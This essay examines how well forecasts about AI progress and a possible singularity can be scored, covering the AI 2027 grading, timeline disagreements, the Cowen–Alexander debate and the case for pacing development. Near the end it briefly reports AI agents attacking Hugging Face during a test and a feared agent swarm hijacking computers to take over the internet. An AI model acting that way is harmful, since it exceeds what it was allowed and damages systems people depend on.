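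In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in 2025, Wynne and Derr plotted American output per person since 1870 and drew several possible paths to 2050. Output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year, through two world wars and the Great Depression, and one path continues at that rate. On another, which they consider more reasonable than the extreme paths, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. Output per person in 2050 would then be about 3% higher than on the old trend, a difference of a few thousand dollars.

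The chart's two extreme paths show a singularity. According to Richey's *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the path labelled "Singularity: Benign" shoots off the top of the chart, and the one labelled "Singularity: Extinction" drops to zero. The journalist John Thornhill built a column, *Who's right about AI*, around the chart and remarked that central banks rarely "model" the economic impact of human extinction. "Model" is a generous word here, since Richey objects that no model, regression or even spreadsheet lies behind either line.

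Wynne and Derr would probably agree, since they call both lines hypothetical and see little evidence for putting much weight on either. But they also define the singularity as leading to "rapid and unpredictable changes", and still draw two paths those changes could take. The lines mark the ends of a range from nothing to almost everything. Because Wynne and Derr assign no probability to any part of that range, the lines are compatible with almost any belief about a singularity. If they had written 5% beside the benign line, readers could have compared that figure with other people's and asked what supported it.

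Their ordinary paths commit them to much more. The 0.3 points is the lowest estimate from economists at Goldman Sachs, whose median was 1.5 points and highest was 3. Over ten years, an extra 0.3 points a year would leave people in 2050 about 3% richer than on the old trend, while an extra 3 points a year would leave them about a third richer. Official statistics can distinguish those outcomes, so these paths are a forecast in a way that the singularity lines are not.

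*AI 2027* remains the best example of a forecast sequence. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working events out in detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. He and his colleagues wanted the most plausible story they could tell at that level of detail. The whole sequence almost certainly won't happen as written, so it is more useful to judge the forecast by how far its dates and measurements differ from events, and in which direction.

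### Why forecasts past the horizon are hard to settle

A forecast resolves when a rule stated in advance settles it as right or wrong. The rule needs a measurable quantity, and past the horizon that quantity may stop making sense. Scott Alexander ran into this problem in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimated how long after AGI arrived AI would actually do half of those jobs, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. He declined to give a 75% figure, because by then other changes would have made the idea of AI spreading through the economy obsolete.

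This kind of horizon is more useful than Vinge's. Alexander says which question will no longer be worth asking and roughly when, rather than claiming that nobody can know anything about the later period.

Economic output may have the same problem. In Wynne and Derr's benign singularity, machines make everything and scarcity disappears. Statisticians value goods at market prices, and goods that aren't scarce tend to be very cheap. Depending on how the statisticians adjusted for falling prices, measured output could level off despite extraordinary abundance. The benign line would then be wrong about measured output, even though the abundance it predicted had arrived.

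Many forecasts are also conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the forecasters hadn't thought much about whether they were allowing for a deliberate slowdown, and some assumed they weren't. The decision makes sense, since a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen otherwise. But the condition may well fail. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on all the leading laboratories to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If 2028 begins without a superhuman researcher, people could argue about whether the forecast was wrong or the companies had slowed down enough to excuse it.

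If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. Any review of these forecasts will therefore find only ones that failed or are still unresolved, however good the forecasters were. The lack of successes can't show that the warnings are foolish, though it doesn't support them either.

Even short-range forecasts about AI can be hard to settle. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisited predictions made that January, including one that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster first thought this prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous on a closer look. Writing a clever proof is a different achievement from getting a paper accepted, and people often discover which one their wording covers only when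 an event tests it.

A forecast is easier to score if the forecaster first writes down what would count as its coming true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough for events to falsify it, describes what would have to happen on the way, and concludes that it probably won't come true. Armstrong and Sotala recommend the same exercise, and warn that it often makes a bold claim much weaker. When a writer predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, for example, a reader has to work out what would and wouldn't count as one.

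### What partial knowledge is worth

Forecasters often score yes-or-no questions with a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the probability a forecaster gives to "yes", and o is 1 when the answer turns out to be yes and 0 when it turns out to be no, the Brier score for that question is

(p − o)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

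A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time scores 0.2², or 0.04, on the four questions in five they get right and 0.8², or 0.64, on the one they get wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is still much better than the score of the person who never commits.

Overconfidence quickly reduces that advantage. If the same forecaster had said 99% on the same questions, the average would have risen to about 0.20. Someone who says 95% and is right only 60% of the time averages 0.36, which is worse than always answering 50%. A critic who would rather hear "I don't know" than a badly overconfident forecast therefore has a point, but a forecaster who has partial knowledge and states it honestly does better than either.

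The score also makes the idea of a prediction horizon testable. If nobody can say anything useful about events more than ten years away, then no forecaster will consistently score better on those events than a person who has no idea. Testing this requires deciding what a person with no idea would answer, which is harder than it sounds.

The answer again depends on how people divide the outcomes. Suppose someone with no idea when human-level AI will arrive gives 50% each to "before 2030" and "2030 or later". Another person with no idea divides the future into "before 2030", "the 2030s", "the 2040s" and "later or never", and gives each 25%. If human-level AI doesn't arrive before 2030, the first person scores 0.25 on that question and the second scores 0.06. If it does, the second scores 0.56. Their forecasts differ even though both claim the same ignorance. Dividing the outcomes sensibly requires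 some knowledge of the subject. For events that happen regularly, forecasters can avoid this problem by comparing their forecasts with the past frequency, but there is no past frequency for the arrival of superhuman machines.

### The record of dates

I. J. Good made one of the earliest dated forecasts. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his wording is too vague to tell how bad the forecast was. If he meant 51%, his Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. If he meant 90%, it is 0.81.

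The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still about four years away. But in the same paragraph he said he believed it would arrive within the next thirty years, which means by 2023, and by most people's standards it didn't.

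The question may be hard to settle even in 2030. Vinge allowed superhuman intelligence to come from links between people and computers so close that we could reasonably consider the users superhuman. He also said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time. On a generous reading, then, superhuman intelligence already existed when he wrote. He clearly meant something much bigger, but he didn't say how much bigger.

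Armstrong and Sotala started from a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. So did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

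A popular explanation for such dates is that people expect the technology just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan. Only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the explanation doesn't fit. A date about twenty years away also appeals to forecasters because it lets them claim to work on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before they retire.

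The study damages the authority of experts on this question, but it doesn't show that human-level AI always stays twenty years away. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 2010 meant 2030, which no longer looks absurd. Armstrong and Sotala also acknowledge that similar dates don't prove equal accuracy. Their stronger argument is about feedback. Psychologists have found that how well experts judge depends on how quickly they learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI may not find out for decades.

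Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take, even creative work such as making a video game. They are bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous problem will be solved. A date for human-level AI is only as reliable as the forecaster's reasons for thinking that the remaining work is grind. Many forecasters projected when computing power would match an estimate of the brain's without giving such reasons.

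### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" is unusual because it forecast five years in some detail, and those years are now nearly over. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says a reader who missed the date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. AI as Normal Technology judged the essay good on the technology but poor on its social effects. That assessment carries more weight than Alexander's because he was by then working with Kokotajlo, while Narayanan and Kapoor hold a very different view of AI's future and had no reason to flatter him.

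One good essay is limited evidence. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember this essay partly because it turned out well. But luck is a less likely explanation for the difference in accuracy between its predictions about technology and those about society, because the same person made both at the same time and with the same care.

*AI 2027* includes numerical forecasts that can be checked. In September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found events about a month behind the scenario, though the forecasts it checked looked only a few months ahead. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then compared the speed of progress on each measure with the forecast speed, so that 100% means exactly on schedule. The overall result was about 65%. At that rate, the takeoff that lasts through 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to the middle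 of 2029.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | A growing effect through 2025 | Far behind schedule |

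The grade depends on which curve and which measures are used. The length of programming task that AI can finish 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. The same measurement is therefore either close to the forecast or far below it, depending on which curve is treated as the forecast. A critic at Second Thoughts complained that the overall 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's contribution to research stood at only 17% of the forecast. The AI 2027 side replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario, and revenue is some evidence of usefulness in the real world.

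By August the group had raised its grade to between 70% and 90%, but it had also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, so the two grades aren't fully comparable. The biggest error was now in the prediction of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, on which the group's chosen survey showed no progress. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together by the middle of 2026, and the forecasters saw no sign that it had. The second scenario predicted revenue and computing power fairly well but did much worse on what governments and the public would do, which is roughly the same weakness as the first scenario had.

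AI's effect on the speed of research had lagged far behind the scenario, but then it seemed to jump. In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone is multiplying the pace by 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their own model, run with the settings of its most aggressive forecaster, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If the speed-up is real, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92.

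Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. Greenblatt had expected progress this year to run at 1.15 to 1.3 times its old pace. In August, Kokotajlo had taken some comfort that three methods of dating the automation of programming nearly agreed, but their agreement did little to rule out a surprise from the feedback loop itself.

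The model may not have failed, however. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2, and the event that the model gave a low probability would not have happened. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the event that led forecasters to change their dates.

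### Current dates and what they date

Current forecasts range from next year to the 2030s and beyond. Zvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that part of the spread comes from people forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, for example, now tracks at least three milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose. Next come the superhuman researcher and then an AI better than top human experts at virtually every task.

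| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Automated researchers worth more to a company than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | A superhuman researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An automated coder | Middle of 2028 |
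| Lifland, April 2026 | An automated coder | Middle of 2030 |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

A forecaster's date can shift by a year or more depending on which milestone it refers to. In the grading that Lifland and Kokotajlo published in February, Kokotajlo expected about one year between the full automation of programming and superintelligence, while Lifland expected about two.

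Differences in definition can't explain the largest gap, though. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give their most demanding milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, a 35 to 65% chance before 2028. Alexander gave his easier milestone only a 25% chance by 2027, and a one in four chance of coming after 2045 or never.

Some of this gap arises because the forecasts were made at different times and on different assumptions. Alexander gave his figures before METR's November report, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single reason for their change. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, while a forecast of the actual date has to allow for a slowdown. But forecasters disagree even when they share a definition, a model and evidence. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder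 was two years earlier than Lifland's. Zvi accepted much of the November update and still put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%. These forecasters disagree about how strongly AI will speed up its own improvement.

The forecast dates have also moved a lot. According to HotNews.ro, the AI Futures group began the year expecting autonomous programming in the early 2030s. By April Kokotajlo expected it in 2028, and by November the whole group thought that even a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, and this group has moved its dates both earlier and later. Still, a date that shifts by several years within one year should come with a very wide range.

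### Where foresight runs out

The record shows limits on prediction that depend more on the question than on any single future date. Forecasters have done best over a year or two, on quantities that companies were already increasing on purpose, such as computing power and revenue. Even here they make sizeable mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which forecasters expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the best was 81%, and predicted only about half the actual revenue of the leading AI companies. Both forecasts got the direction right and were still far more informative than no forecast at all.

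Forecasts have had a shorter useful range when feedback is involved. Several of the best-informed forecasters failed to predict, even a few months ahead, how much AI would speed up research at one company. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict when an intelligence explosion will happen, because the date depends mostly on the strength of the feedback.

Social effects have been the hardest to foresee, and the record supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than Vinge. Kokotajlo's mistakes about society concerned 2021 to 2026, when no superhuman mind was in control. People and governments were already hard to predict without Vinge's horizon, though it might make them harder to predict. Von Foerster's population formula had earlier failed when families became smaller.

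Nobody has a track record of predicting what happens after superhuman machines arrive. Every forecast about that period is still open, including Ray Kurzweil's claim, quoted in FAI's *kurzweilomics revisited*, that by 2040 the debts that worried Americans in 2005 would look like a molehill beside their wealth. The failed forecasts by Good and others were about when the machines would arrive, so they don't show whether people will be able to predict what follows. The scores so far are consistent both with prediction becoming impossible at that point and with it becoming gradually harder.

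Better measurements may soon be possible, because AI systems have become good forecasters. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. That challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, though a system that only equals the best people doesn't contradict it. A system that can answer thousands of questions cheaply could show how accuracy declines as events get further away, and whether it declines much sooner on some subjects than on others.

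AI forecasting would help less with the questions that matter most here. Almost anything we want to ask about the world after superhuman AI is a conditional question, of the form "if this happens, what then?" About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute, a leading group in the science of forecasting, tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

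## What uncertainty about the outcome implies for decisions

People have to decide how to build superhuman machines before they know what those machines will do. In 1998, Bostrom objected to Unpredictability on the grounds that if we knew nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to steer towards a good outcome.

A person who accepted complete ignorance about the outcome should do whatever is easiest beforehand, which probably means skipping the safety checks. But that person would also have no reason to build superhuman machines in the hope of cured diseases or great wealth, since those are predictions too.

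People can reduce a risk without knowing how large it is. Someone may have no idea whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 40% and still be confident that checking a machine's goals before release lowers it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If the probability were fixed, people could choose only whether to build AI. He thinks developers and governments can change it, so how they build AI matters too.

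Hardly anyone acts as if Bostrom's premise were true. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, says that nobody knows what automating intelligence will lead to, yet he argues for spending resources on reducing catastrophic risks. (After finishing the paper, he took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.) More often, people call the future unknowable when someone describes a disaster, but go on making plans that assume there won't be one.

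### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument from uncertainty on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on 27 March 2023. The Free Press reprinted the post as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen wrote that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and technology did not change radically. He thought American dominance was under strain and expected AI to bring radical technological change.

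Nobody at the start of printing foresaw its effects, which included the scientific revolution and, in Cowen's account, the wars of religion. He concluded that the right attitude to predictions of human extinction is "radical agnosticism", and that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also warned that arguing about such scenarios distorts judgment, because destruction is easier to describe than a world in which everything fits together. The longer people speculate from a blank slate, he argued, the more pessimistic they become.

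Cowen's better argument doesn't require AI to be safe, and none of this shows that it is. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the calm period is ending whatever we do about AI. A society that halts AI also faces an unknown future, may get nothing in return, and might leave China to build the most powerful systems. So anyone who opposes going ahead because we know too little has to explain how we know enough to justify stopping.

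The blogger Noah Smith (2023) liked Cowen's post but disputed one of its premises, because he thought radical technological change had already been under way for more than a decade. This hardly weakens Cowen's conclusion, since either way there would be no calm period left to protect.

A more serious problem is that Cowen doesn't remain agnostic. He says nobody is good at predicting the medium-term effects of a radical technology, yet he predicts that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms, that it could prolong American dominance and that international cooperation on AI won't happen. He also supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it. That is sensible, but it assumes we know enough to tell which research would help.

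His point that each specific scenario is unlikely also doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. If there are a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios with a 1% chance each, and twenty of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 20%.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's argument in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that a situation is completely uncertain and "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander looked for a stronger version of the argument and tested three candidates on a hypothetical case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

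One argument from base rates is that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. But the same reasoning would apply to an approaching alien starship, and few people would find it reassuring then. Alexander also shows how easily someone can choose a base rate to suit a conclusion. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming have failed to kill everyone, but he also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species succeeded a less intelligent one, and says that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. This comparison is shaky, since some of those predecessors evolved into their successors. But anyone who rejects it for that reason is already arguing about which past cases resemble AI, and Alexander's complaint is that Cowen offered no such argument.

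The next argument is that death is only one possibility among many. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, or they might be long dead. Someone who lists a hundred such possibilities could put the chance that the aliens kill us at 1%, and listing another hundred would halve it. The last argument is that a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people and took this as a reason not to worry.

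He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, and interpreted a survey as suggesting that the median AI researcher would say 5 to 10%. He wanted Cowen to give a figure too, because readers could take "distant possibility" both as an admission that the risk is real and as a reason to ignore it.

Alexander also makes a mistake near the end, where he writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule would give three rival stories about the aliens a total probability of 150%, so it fails for the same reason as counting stories does.

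Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't justify confidence that AI is safe, since not knowing a probability doesn't make it low. But none of his three candidate readings of Cowen's post is its strongest argument, that no calm period is available. Alexander also didn't show, or claim to show, that halting AI would be safer than continuing.

Cowen later moved away from pure agnosticism. That May, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power in response to a risk that was far from certain. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a talk in which he forecast that, because of human bottlenecks, AI would raise growth only from about 2% to 2.5% a year. Having made that forecast, he can hardly object in principle to other people's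 predictions about AI.

Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that someone could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, and that some of it, such as buying shares in Nvidia, had paid off well. Such advice is consistent with their worry. Suppose an investor gives a 10% chance to extinction and a 90% chance to a boom in which AI shares triple. Money is worthless to the investor if humanity goes extinct, so the shares look as attractive as they would to somebody who saw no danger. Cowen's challenge therefore tests forecasts of a boom or a crash better than it tests forecasts of extinction.

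Alexander returned to the subject in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), this time to defend people whose warnings have failed before. He imagines a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. If a harmful dose exists but nobody knows what it is, a cautious doctor will warn the patient too early, perhaps several times. Each safe dose is some evidence about the next one, but it doesn't show that every dose is safe.

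### When a precaution pays

How much uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the probability p of a loss of 50. On average it saves

½ × p × 50 = 25p,

so it pays when 25p is greater than 1, that is, when p exceeds 4%.

Uncertainty about p makes the choice hard only when the plausible range includes 4%, as a range of 1% to 10% does. If the range runs from 5% to 33%, everyone should take the precaution, without having to settle which figure is right, and if it runs from 0.1% to 3%, nobody should.

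Even then, people who are willing to average over their uncertainty can decide. If 1% and 10% seem equally likely, the average is 5.5%, and the precaution saves 1.375 on average for a cost of 1. The average can also exceed the threshold when disaster seems very unlikely. Someone who is 90% sure there is no risk, but thinks there is a 10% chance the risk is 50%, has an average of 5% and should pay. People who distrust such averages can compare the possible mistakes instead. If the risk is between 1% and 10%, paying wastes at most 0.75, while refusing loses at most 1.5.

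The 4% threshold comes from invented numbers, and other numbers move it a long way.

| Change to the example | The precaution pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| It costs 10 instead of 1 | 40% |
| It reduces p by a tenth instead of half | 20% |
| It creates a 2% risk of a separate loss of 50 | 8% |
| The loss is 5,000 instead of 50 | 0.04% |

Cowen can therefore support alignment research and oppose a halt without contradicting himself, since the research requires few resources and a halt would mean giving up a great deal. His warnings about China and about a more powerful state belong in the fourth row, because they concern dangers that the precaution would create. A halt would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI would bring such cures sooner, more people would die with each year of delay.

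If extinction counted as an infinite loss, as the last row may suggest, any risk of it above zero would justify any precaution, however extreme, including defences against alien starships. The rule would also not help in deciding whether to go ahead with AI or halt, since both carry some chance of extinction.

The example also assumes that people must choose now. Suppose again that p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and that research will soon show which. Paying now has an average net benefit of 0.375. People who wait can pay if p turns out to be 10% and not pay if it turns out to be 1%, which doubles the average net benefit to 0.75. Waiting is therefore better unless, if p is 10%, there is more than an even chance that people will find out too late to act. This exception could well matter for AI, because an intelligence explosion might leave little time between clear evidence and the loss.

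### Resilience, preparation and pacing

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because nobody can foresee AI's social effects, policymakers should respond quickly to surprises rather than rely on "the false comfort of prediction". They call this resilience, and recommend it for both possible catastrophes and less dramatic, widespread harms. A hospital that keeps paper copies of its records, for example, can go on working after a cyberattack, a software fault or a flood without having predicted any of them. In the earlier numerical example, resilience would reduce the loss rather than its probability, p, and cutting the loss from 50 to 25 would be worth as much as halving p.

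Resilience works only if people survive the first harm and have time to learn from it, so the policy depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities improve quickly. They also say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that keeping control of AI systems without aligning them doesn't seem particularly hard. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against both claims, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving agents a route to the internet is a form of deployment, and that the damage was small. They are also turning their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system, which could help show whether their forecast is failing.

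In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse recommend preparing early. They argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress within a few years and force societies to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions, perhaps about new weapons, claims to resources in space, or the moral status of digital minds. People can leave some of these problems until they have better AI to advise them, but others may be impossible to fix by then. Good advice about constitutions would come too late, for example, if one group had already used AI to seize control of a state.

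This policy also depends on forecasts that progress will speed up enough to outpace institutions and that people can identify at least some of the important decisions in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt both. But preparation often takes few resources, so it can be worthwhile even if a fast takeoff is unlikely. The main danger is that laws written for an imagined situation may fit the real one badly and be hard to repeal.

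Slowing development is the most burdensome of these policies, and its supporters have asked for quite different amounts of it. Employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, later counted 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the frontier of automated AI development, wording that Fortune (2026) calls careful and slightly vague. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted a modest precaution that would make slowing down possible later, which is sensible while the evidence is still coming in.

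According to Notebookcheck, the letter is based on a forecast by the leading companies, which believe they may be close to automating AI research. After that, the speed of human work would no longer limit progress. If they are wrong, governments will have built tools they don't need. The harm would probably be modest, although governments might keep their powers to monitor AI companies after the reason for granting them is gone.

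In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He says a delay made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people can learn during it, and Amodei is forecasting that researchers will learn enough about alignment.

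He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If nothing has happened by September 2027, that won't show whether he was right, because he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of it, and his proposals are meant to prevent it. His position also gives him an interest in pacing, since an agreement that kept AI companies in their current order would suit one near the front. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to check his claims against other people's evidence. His first step, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, would make this easier.

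Pacing also requires rivals to cooperate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground without making the others any safer. Countries have the same problem, and Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

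The first official reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. By November Amodei was proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He also welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. In 2023 Cowen had seen no prospect of international cooperation on AI, so the hotline is more than he expected, but neither country has agreed to slow down.
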